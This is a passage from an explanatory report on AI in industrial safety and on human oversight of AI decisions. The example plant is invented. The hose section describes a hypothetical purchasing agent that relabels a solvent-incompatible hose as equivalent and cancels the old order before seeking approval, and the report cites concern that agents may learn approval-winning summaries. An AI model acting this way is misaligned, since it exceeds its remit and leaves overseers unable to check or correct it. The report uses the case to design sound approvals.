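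| The operator relies on the AI that caused the fault | 1/10 × 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| The same fault in the AI also disables the shutdown | 1/10 × 1 × 1 × 1/100 | 1 in 1,000 a year |

The last row shows why the AI should not have permission to change the shutdown's settings. If it did, a single fault could remove two layers at once and leave only the relief valve.

Layers can also depend on each other because they share ordinary equipment. Suppose the operator and the shutdown both rely on one pressure gauge, which causes half of the shutdown's failures. Both layers fail whenever the gauge sticks. The frequency is then about 5.5 in a million a year, although the plant still nominally has three layers.

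If the plant's target is no more than two in a million a year, its managers have to make up for the layer they lost. They could give the operator a separate gauge and an alarm that doesn't pass through the AI. Or they could leave the operator out of the calculation and improve the shutdown until it fails only one time in 1,000, which would bring the risk back to one in a million. The second option costs more in sensors and testing, but it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

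Even when the operator has his own gauge, engineers commonly apply the one-in-ten figure only if he also has a clear alarm, written instructions, training and at least ten minutes or so to act. Alarm overload can defeat all of these. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. AI could help by grouping alarms that share a cause, but the pressure alarm on which the operator's layer depends should reach him regardless of how the AI interprets it.

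By the same arithmetic, if the plant bypasses its shutdown for three days a year, the risk on those days is 100 times as high, and the average over the year rises from 1 to about 1.8 in a million. This is still within the target, but a fourth day would push the average above it.

AI can also raise the risk even when every protection layer works as designed. If the software saves energy by running the process closer to its limits, and cooling faults start to happen every year, the vessel will burst ten times as often. The hazard team therefore has to ask how often the AI will trigger the safeguards, as well as whether it can interfere with them.

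### What the functional safety standards allow AI to do

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when needed. The basic standard, IEC 61508 (second edition, 2010), grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions that a process needs no more than once a year, SIL 1 means failing between one time in ten and one in 100. SIL 2 means failing between one time in 100 and one in 1,000, and each further level is ten times stricter. The plant's shutdown fails one time in 100, which puts it on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

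IEC 61511 adapts these ideas to chemical and similar plants. It lets a company credit a control system that wasn't built for safety with reducing a risk by at most a factor of ten. AI software that runs the cooling would presumably fall under this limit, however well it had performed. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots and robot cells, states the safety functions and how reliable each must be more explicitly than the 2011 edition did.

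All three standards are voluntary, but following them can help a company show that it complies with the law. OSHA requires employers with covered processes to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice, and it has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of such practice. In the EU, a machine built to a standard that the Commission has listed for this purpose is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

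These standards are hard to apply to machine learning. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions AI only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. One reason for caution is that testing alone can't establish the reliability that safety functions need. Robot safety functions often have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers would need about three million hours of testing without such a failure, or roughly 340 years, to show this with 95% confidence. For a relay or a simple circuit, they can use known failure rates and trace every path through the logic, but nobody can yet trace a large neural network that way.

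ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can show is safe enough using existing standards, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. It also separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that only helps engineers develop one and AI that can't affect one. The report gives advice but sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification meant to set them, was still in preparation in 2025. As of August 2026, no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe.

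Until they are, it seems safest to let AI add stops but never prevent them. At the invented plant, a vision model could slow the robot when a technician turns towards its cell, while the laser scanner still stops the arm if she comes too close. If the model fails, she has the same protection as before. But if someone moves the scanner's boundary inwards, assuming the robot will already have slowed down, her safety will depend on the model.

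### When EU law treats AI as a safety component

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, AI in products is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements.

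The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component and has been in force since 27 July 2026. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them, whatever its purpose.

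The amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. However, such AI is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives examples of both routes. AI qualifies by the first route if it has a safety function, such as detecting a person in a robot cell and triggering a safe stop, monitoring gas and triggering a shutdown, or predicting runaway pressure and acting on the prediction. Software that times the closing of lift doors may only be meant to make the lift efficient, but it qualifies by the second route because the doors could crush someone if it malfunctioned.

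The second route matters because the provider, the company that develops the AI and puts its name on it, determines the intended purpose. Without this route, a provider could escape the rules by describing a risky system as an efficiency tool. Suppose the invented plant buys software that speeds up the robot to raise output. If the software could make the arm move faster than the scanner's boundary allows for, its failure would endanger the technician, so it would count as a safety component even if the supplier called it an optimiser. A separate speed limiter that makes this impossible would protect the technician, which is the better reason to fit one, and would also give the supplier a good argument that the software is not a safety component.

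The camera over the filling line is a harder case, but it is probably not high-risk. It does quality control, yet a patient may get an infection if it misses a crack, and the definition refers to the health of "persons" without specifying which persons. However, both conditions have to hold. Medicines law is not among the listed product laws, and a camera that doesn't protect people from the inspection machine doesn't normally trigger a third-party assessment of that machine. If engineers also used the camera to stop the line when it detected a hand near the needles, it would then have a safety function.

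Which machines need a third-party assessment is also partly unclear. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories that require one. Two of them concern safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", a phrase the regulation doesn't define. A model that keeps learning in the factory surely falls under it, but a manufacturer could argue that a model frozen before sale no longer evolves.

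A company can't avoid the high-risk class by having a person approve the output. According to Mondaq, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on classification, because the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The guidelines are not final law, and were out for comment in May 2026, before the legislature adopted the new definition.

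### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. It leaves room for different arrangements, because the measures have to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

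- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each output. Article 14 requires such approval only for one kind of biometric identification, where two people must verify each match before anyone acts on it.

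Some of these abilities need careful interpretation when the AI performs a safety function. Suppose the solvent building has an AI gas monitor that triggers a shutdown when it detects a leak. An operator who could override the monitor could cancel the shutdown during a real leak, mistaking it for another false alarm. The words "appropriate and proportionate" should allow the designer to withhold that option. The operator could still override the monitor when it reports clean air, by shutting the process down.

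The stop button poses a similar problem, because halting the gas monitor is unsafe if the solvent keeps flowing. For the system to halt "in a safe state", the button has to stop the process as well or switch monitoring to a conventional detector.

The AI Act's provision on automation bias requires little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, notes that providers have to enable awareness of the bias, and concludes that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A warning on the gas monitor's screen would make the operator aware of the bias, but it wouldn't help him if he had 40 other alarms to answer and no second detector to check.

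The Machinery Regulation goes further by requiring makers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles that include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This counts against any design in which a person watches an AI-driven machine for hours in case it errs. Makers also have to consider, where relevant, how an autonomous machine can show operators what it is about to do and why. A signal of a robot's next movement gives a technician something to act on, unlike a screen that reads "normal" all day.

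### What binds the machine maker and what binds the factory

Until 20 January 2027, machine makers in the EU work under the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, which applies through national laws. It requires a risk assessment, guards and emergency stops, but it long predates the use of machine learning in safety functions. A maker who uses AI still has to show that the machine is safe, but the directive has no requirements written for AI.

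The Machinery Regulation then replaces the directive. Makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour will have to keep them within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machines at all times. The machines must also be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. Investigators could use it to find out why a robot failed to stop.

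The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose technical requirements apply directly, so Article 14 will not itself bind machine makers. Instead, the Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, makers may rely on standards listed under the AI Act. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

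Only machinery moved, so pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which apply to AI in products from 2 August 2028. The invented plant could therefore have a robot cell under one set of rules and a gas monitor under another. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislature chose fixed dates that don't depend on when standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

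| EU rule | Status in late November 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC | In force through national laws until 20 January 2027 | Machine makers |
| Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Machine makers, including factories that build machines for their own use |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | Machine makers |
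| AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres | Apply from 2 August 2028 | Providers, and companies that use the AI |
| Directive 2009/104/EC on work equipment | In force through national laws | Employers |
| Directive 1999/92/EC on explosive atmospheres | In force through national laws | Employers whose workplaces may have them |

The factory's duties come mainly from the last two rows. As an employer, the invented plant must give its workers suitable equipment, maintain it, and train them to use it, whether or not the equipment contains AI. Member states may also set their own rules for the use of machines, as long as these don't require changes that conflict with the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act also lets them give workers stronger protection when employers use AI, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the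 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A company with plants in several countries therefore has to check each country's law.

Companies that use AI already have a duty to address their staff's AI literacy, which has applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so companies must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Training operators to recognise the gas monitor's typical errors would be a sensible way to comply.

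From August 2028, Article 26 of the AI Act will require companies that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This will cover the gas monitor. It apparently won't cover the robot cell, because the European Union's amendment omits Article 26 from the provisions that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. The omission is understandable, since that regulation deals with how companies design and build machines, but the duty to put a competent person in charge of an AI-driven robot will therefore come from general workplace safety law.

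A factory can also take on a manufacturer's duties without meaning to. Under the Machinery Regulation, a company that builds a machine for its own use is its manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies a machine has the same duties. A modification is substantial if the original manufacturer didn't plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires new protective measures. The change can be purely digital. For example, if the plant's engineers load new vision software so that the robot can work without its fence, and this requires new protective devices and changes to the safety controls, the plant must carry out the risk assessment and is responsible for the safety of the modified cell.

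## When does an AI recommendation become the decision?

An AI recommendation has in effect become the decision when the person who approves it has no realistic way to decide otherwise. This can happen even if company policy gives them final authority, because the AI may have chosen what they see or already taken steps that make it hard to refuse. AI output is decision support only if the person using it has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different answer.

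### Four functions, automated to different degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system may do a lot of one and little of another. The table applies this model to restarting the solvent process at the invented plant after a shutdown.

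| Function | Low degree of automation | High degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software displays every sensor reading | Software displays only the readings it selects |
| Analysing information | Software plots the pressure over time | Software predicts whether a restart is safe |
| Choosing an action | Software lists the possible actions | Software picks one |
| Carrying out the action | The engineer opens each valve herself | Software runs the whole restart |

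Parasuraman and his co-authors rate how far a computer takes over the choice of action on a ten-level scale that Sheridan had developed earlier with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them down to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, so there is a human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At level 10 the computer acts by itself and ignores the person.

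The step from level 5 to level 6 is easy to overlook because the screen may have the same two buttons. Suppose the clerk who reviews invoices is ill for a day. At level 5, the invoice agent needs her approval, so nothing gets paid until she returns. At level 6, it pays unless she objects within four hours, so it pays every invoice that arrives while she is out, and the log shows no objections even though she reviewed none of them.

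The scale also shows that a machine can shape a decision before it recommends anything. At level 3, a buyer who sees three of fourteen quotes can choose freely, but only among those three.

### How a screen can settle the matter

Suppose software reads the 60 entries in a batch's production log and shows a quality reviewer only the five it rates as important. It leaves out an entry recording that the air pressure in the filling room dropped for eleven minutes, which could have let in unfiltered air. The five entries she sees are harmless, so she approves the batch record. The software made no recommendation and she made the decision herself, but she didn't know about the pressure drop, which should have stopped her from approving the batch.

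Parasuraman and his co-authors distinguish highlighting, which leaves the original information in view, from filtering, which removes some of it. If the software had highlighted five entries and left the other 55 on the screen, the reviewer could still have found the pressure drop. Reading the whole log might take her half an hour instead of three minutes, but the plant fills only four batches a week, so there is plenty of time for it. If the plant had hundreds of logs a week, reviewers could read a random sample in full to learn what the software leaves out.

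For high-risk decisions, the 2000 paper favours automating information gathering and analysis more fully than the choice of action. That is good advice if the information is reliable and people can inspect it, but it offers little protection if the analysis leaves only one sensible choice, as when a screen shows "no significant deviations" above a button marked "approve".

The phrase "human in the loop" can hide all of this. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares its use to greenwashing, which makes a product look better for the environment than it is. The paper points out that the phrase mixes up two kinds of loop. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information and doesn't usually expect you to act. In a control loop, readings come in from a machine and instructions go back to it, as when an operator watches a temperature and adjusts a valve. Someone who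 approves a batch record or an invoice may be in neither kind of loop.

The paper suggests asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence shows it. If there is no evident effect, it describes the claim of human oversight as likely to be humanwashing. That is a little harsh on a company that has just introduced a review and hasn't had time to measure its effect, and the paper is a short conceptual argument without its own data. But these are good questions for a manufacturer to ask both a software vendor and itself.

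### Tests of whether a person still decides

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, as opposed to a formality. Three of its four conditions, which concern information, authority and a means to intervene, resemble those of Gaube and colleagues. The fourth is that the overseer's intentions fit the role. The document offers no legal interpretation, and most of its examples concern decisions about people. The conditions apply just as well to decisions about products and payments, where a manufacturer could turn them into five questions about each approval:

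- Can the reviewer check evidence other than the AI's output? Someone who approves an AI-written incident report should be able to open the sensor records and talk to the operator.
- Does she have enough time? If a deviation report takes 24 minutes to read and she has to clear 60 in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each.
- Would she recognise a wrong answer? A buyer can judge a price but may know nothing about which rubbers survive contact with a solvent.
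- Can she refuse without penalty? If approving takes one click and refusing takes a form and a meeting with her manager, refusal has a price.
- Does she record her reasons, including something the AI didn't supply? Reasons she has copied from the AI's own explanation show only that she can copy.

A "no" to even one of the five questions can be enough to make the approval a formality. For example, a chemist who has every record but no time to read them isn't really making the decision, and neither is a clerk who has plenty of time but doesn't understand them. Five "yes" answers mean only that the reviewer could disagree for good reasons. Whether she finds the errors needs to be measured separately.

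Companies are probably most likely to deceive themselves about whether staff have the authority to refuse a recommendation, because a written policy can grant that authority even when staff can't use it. The EDPS describes how Poland's public employment services used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were allowed to override the algorithm, but they had too much work, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

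In Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, staff were responsible for checking automated debt notices to people on welfare. Their managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without reviewing them properly. A factory would repeat the mistake if it let a shift supervisor whose bonus depends on output release batches the software had put on hold.

Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the decision is automated. For the invented plant, this would mean testing the AI as thoroughly as if no one reviewed its output. The draft Annex 22 accepts less testing where an operator decides, but the stricter approach seems the safer starting point until the plant has evidence that its reviewers find errors.

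EDPS also suggests that, if there is time, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. A quality reviewer could rate a deviation as minor or major from the operator's report before opening the AI's rating. This takes longer, but it gives her an opinion to defend, and the plant gets a record of how often the two ratings differ.

### When EU law treats a score as the decision

In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on a recommendation that nearly always determined the outcome. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave it a score that estimated how likely she was to repay. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

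The case concerned Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies across the EU to organisations that process personal data. The article gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

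The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself meet all three conditions if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The bank's final step therefore did not take SCHUFA's score outside the article.

The CJEU ruled this way partly because it saw a risk that companies would get around the law by splitting the work of scoring and lending. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to the applicant, and the bank usually couldn't explain it because it didn't know it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that it had been less clear whether a score could count as a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders used it. The CJEU might have ruled differently on a score that lenders weighed against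 much other evidence.

Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The ruling covers only decisions about individuals, so it doesn't apply to a vial, a batch or a pressure reading, however closely people follow the software. But it could matter to the invented plant as an employer. If a staffing agency's software scores temporary workers for reliability and the plant turns away almost everyone who scores below 60, the score would probably count as a decision about each worker, even though a supervisor at the plant clicks "decline". The article could also cover an automatic hold on an invoice if the hold leaves a self-employed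 electrician without income.

### What an override rate can prove

The SCHUFA ruling depended on how often lenders followed the credit score. A manufacturer can measure this with the override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. The override rate is informative only alongside the AI's error rate.

Suppose clerks at the invented plant review all of the AI's recommendations to pay or hold an invoice, about 10,000 in total. The AI is wrong 100 times (1%), and the clerks override it 10 times (0.1%). Even if every override is right, the clerks catch only 10 of the 100 errors. In general, the share of errors that reviewers catch can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, which here is 0.1% ÷ 1%, or one tenth.

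To use this test, the plant needs an estimate of the AI's error rate that doesn't come from the clerks' overrides. Experienced accountants could work through 1,000 random invoices without seeing the AI's answers. If the AI is wrong on 10 of them, its true error rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. Even at 0.5%, the clerks would catch no more than a fifth of the errors.

A low override rate is not bad in itself. If the AI were wrong in only one case in 2,000, the same clerks could be catching every error. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. By overriding the other 5%, the officers could have corrected every error if the system was wrong in 2% of cases, but at most a quarter of its errors if it was wrong in 20%. The 95% figure is therefore only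 a reason to investigate.

A high override rate does not prove good review either, because reviewers can also overturn correct recommendations. The table compares three groups of clerks, each reviewing the same 10,000 recommendations. Every recommendation is either to pay or to hold, so changing a correct one always makes it wrong.

| Clerks | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
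|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Override rarely and are always right | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Override 5% at random | 500 | 5 | 495 | 590 |
| Review carefully | 120 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

The clerks who override at random look the most vigilant, but their results are almost six times as bad as those with no review. If managers set a target for overrides, some clerks would start overriding almost at random to meet it.

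Changes in reviewers' behavior over time can reveal more than the override rate alone. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching whether reviewers disagree less as the work gets more complex, spend less time on each item while approving just as many, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. A falling override rate could also mean that the AI has improved, so a company would have to recheck the AI's error rate before drawing a conclusion. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff instead of improving the review.

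### A cheaper hose

An AI agent can make a decision through many small steps, none of which looks like one. Suppose the plant tells a purchasing agent to cut the cost of spare parts and lets it edit purchasing records and the parts catalogue. The agent finds that the plant buys 60 flexible hoses a year, at €400 each, to carry solvent into the pressurised vessel. Switching to a supplier that charges €250 would save €9,000 a year.

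The current hoses have a lining of PTFE, a plastic that withstands almost any solvent. The cheaper ones have a lining of EPDM, a rubber that works well with hot water but swells in toluene, the solvent the plant uses. The two hoses have the same diameter and pressure rating, so the agent records them as equivalent. It enters the new hose in the catalogue under the old part number, cancels the next order from the old supplier and adds the saving to the budget forecast. It asks the purchasing manager to approve the change of supplier only after taking these steps.

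Her screen shows the two prices, the delivery times and the words "equivalent specification", and she approves. As a choice of supplier this is reasonable, since the new one is cheaper and delivers on time. A few weeks later, a maintenance technician takes a hose from the store by its part number and fits it. The lining may shed rubber into the medicine's active ingredient, and if it cracks, the hose could spray flammable solvent across the building.

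The purchasing manager had as much time as she wanted, but she had no sign that the material had changed and no training to know that it mattered. Refusing would also have risked a shortage, because the old order had been cancelled and the plant had only two weeks of hoses left. If the hose fails, investigators will find her approval in the log. The EDPS warns against making the overseer a scapegoat in such cases and recommends looking for the causes in the design of the oversight.

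The agent made the decision that mattered when it recorded the hoses as equivalent. At the sister plant in New Jersey, that entry could also determine whether an engineer reviewed the change. OSHA's required procedure for managing changes doesn't apply to a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that satisfies the design specification, so an agent that wrongly classes a part this way bypasses the review that should have caught the mistake.

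### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Asking for approval at every step would not solve the problem. If the agent takes 45 steps per proposal and makes 20 proposals a week, someone would have to approve 900 steps a week. At two minutes each, that is 30 hours of work, almost all of it spent on harmless steps such as opening a price list.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies now build and use agents makes effective oversight harder. The user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. The agent produces plans, explanations and records faster than she can read them, and its repeated requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which she stops paying attention to what she approves. She then relies on shortcuts, as experienced software developers did in research the paper cites. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that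 code was correct if it passed its tests. The purchasing manager would have trusted a plan in the same way if she had read "find a cheaper supplier of hoses" and inferred that the agent would leave the catalogue alone.

Mitchell and colleagues' more ambitious claim is that overseeing agents weakens the skills that oversight requires. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. An engineer who has approved an agent's choice of materials for three years may no longer remember which rubbers swell in toluene. Mitchell and colleagues add that the AI could get worse too. If developers count approvals as successes and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve without scrutiny.

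This position paper reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on agents comes from software development, including developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Its evidence on skills comes largely from other kinds of automation and from people using chatbots, for example to write essays. None of it comes from tracking people who supervised agents in a factory for months. The paper describes the training loop as a potential one.

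One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a longer plan is under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to authorise actions this way. In response to the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, they agree that these would help but point out that reviewers could still be tired or lack the right training.

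The argument about volume is the strongest because it depends little on psychology. Nobody can give proper attention to 900 approvals a week on top of another job. The claim about lost skills is plausible but less certain. The plant could guard against that loss with little effort by having engineers choose some materials without the agent's help.

### Where approvals have to sit

Before any step that commits the company or makes refusal expensive, someone who understands what the step changes has to approve it. For the hoses, this means approvals at a few such steps.

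| Step | What it settles | Who approves it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for cheaper hoses | Which suppliers anyone considers | No one, provided the quotes that the agent dismissed stay visible |
| Recording two hoses as equivalent | Whether engineers review the change | The process engineer, using the maker's data on the lining |
| Changing the catalogue entry | What technicians fit from then on | The process engineer and the quality unit |
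| Cancelling the old order | Whether the plant can still afford to refuse | The purchasing manager, once the others have approved |
| Signing the new contract | Price and terms | The purchasing manager |

The plant should enforce these approvals through access rights, as it does for suppliers' bank details. The agent should not have permission to change the material of any part that holds pressure or touches the product. Engineers have to list these parts themselves, because an agent that mistakes one lining for another may also fail to recognise which parts are critical.

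Approval at the end can still work if none of the changes has taken effect. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a unit of work and then showing a person all the resulting changes together. At the plant, the agent could draft the catalogue entry, the cancellation and the contract while the old order continues. The process engineer would then see "lining: PTFE changed to EPDM" instead of "saves €9,000 a year", and could refuse without stopping production. Reviewing the drafts together would also show the engineer connections between steps that separate approvals might hide.

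The engineer and the quality reviewer should assess the new lining without seeing each other's answer. EDPS notes that when two people judge in parallel, neither opinion can influence the other. Neither person should earn a bonus from the saving, and Mitchell and colleagues likewise advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits from an approval.

When several people share approval, each may assume that another has checked the hose as a whole. Gaube and colleagues say that organisations that distribute oversight should assign tasks and responsibilities explicitly. Manufacturing Today recommends a named business owner for each decision area. That works well for changes within one area, but the hose change involves purchasing, engineering, quality and maintenance, and each owner could approve their own part without noticing the danger. The plant should also name one person to follow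 the change from the first quote to the first fitted hose. The process engineer is the natural choice because a hose failure would happen in her process, and she needs the authority to stop the change at any point.

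## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Reviewers usually catch some of the AI's mistakes, but they also overturn some of its correct answers, so adding a reviewer can make the final result better or worse. Review works best when a person can check the evidence quickly or has information the AI lacks, and worst when mistakes are rare, as they usually are with a good inspection camera.

### Inspecting circuit boards at Siemens

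*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most useful factory experiment, run in 2021 at a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. Workers were asked to approve or reject photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. The final sample was 48 workers with almost 14 years' experience on average. Each saw a photograph of a good board for comparison and an AI model's score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing where the model had detected a possible fault.

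The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. It was 88.6% for workers who saw only the score, 96.3% for those who also saw the heatmap, and 95.6% for the AI alone.

| Who judged the boards | Defective boards approved (of 28) | Good boards rejected (of 172) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
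| Workers with the score only | about 5 | about 8 | about 13 |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | about 2 | about 1 | about 3 |

Workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI alone. They corrected 86% of its five mistakes but overturned about 13 of its 195 correct answers. Workers with the heatmap corrected 97% of the mistakes and overturned only about three correct answers. Both groups took about five seconds a board.

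Even with the heatmap, workers let through as many defective boards as the AI alone. They caught nearly all the defects it had missed but approved about as many defective boards that it had flagged. Their advantage over the AI came from rejecting fewer good boards, which saves money.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the AI improved the workers' performance. All the workers saw the same five AI mistakes, and other mistakes might have been harder to spot. Senoner and colleagues also excluded two workers for obvious misbehaviour, which they defined as approving every board. Including them didn't change the conclusions, but a real factory's results would include the work of such inspectors. At least one author now works for EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers.

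### When an explanation points to the wrong place

A heatmap can also draw attention away from a fault. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) describes two laboratory experiments measuring this effect. In the second, 30 people checked photographs of 81 chocolate bars for a small fracture, with five seconds per photograph. They always knew whether a simulated AI had classified the bar as faulty. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault.

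When the box marked the real fracture, people missed it 1.9% of the time, compared with 32.7% without a box. When the box marked an intact bar and the fracture was elsewhere, they missed it 54.1% of the time, compared with 29.3% without a box. Eye tracking showed that people missed more fractures with a misplaced box because they searched less. They spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the chocolate instead of 2.6, and they looked at the fracture in 54% of trials instead of 75%.

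A correct box therefore prevented about 31 misses in 100, and a misplaced one caused about 25. On these figures, boxes reduce total misses unless more than about 55% of them are misplaced. But the remaining misses are concentrated among the faults the model locates badly, and those faults may be the dangerous ones. If the camera at the invented plant tended to mark a harmless scratch beside a crack, the marks could make inspectors worse at finding cracks.

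Research on mammograms supports this. Müller and colleagues cite studies in which software's marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient with cancer had none. In one study, the marks helped weaker readers but made the best readers perform worse.

The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found that explanations were associated with better performance on average, although individual studies had conflicting results. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar displays, found that these quite often had no effect or a harmful one. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on choosing job applicants, with 1,403 students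 and personnel staff, and found that explanations did not reduce the negative effect of incorrect advice.

Senoner and colleagues' second experiment gives reason not to generalise from the first. Heatmaps made 113 radiologists more accurate overall at finding lung lesions in X-rays, but the radiologists overruled 51% of the AI's wrong predictions with a heatmap, compared with 58% without one. A likely reason is that an explanation helps most when it leads the reviewer to conclusive evidence. A worker can look where the heatmap points and see at once whether a component is missing, whereas a faint shadow on a lung remains ambiguous even when highlighted.

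### Do people and AI do better together?

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims of human oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either one alone. Reviewers can detect errors and still leave the company worse off, as the Siemens workers without heatmaps did.

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising in tasks that involved creating content. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

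This pattern makes sense if reviewers can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. In the vial test at the invented plant, the camera caught 98% of defects and the inspectors caught 93%. An inspector who always follows the camera will also catch 98%, while one who always relies on her own judgment will catch only 93%. To improve on the camera, she has to disagree with it mainly when it is wrong.

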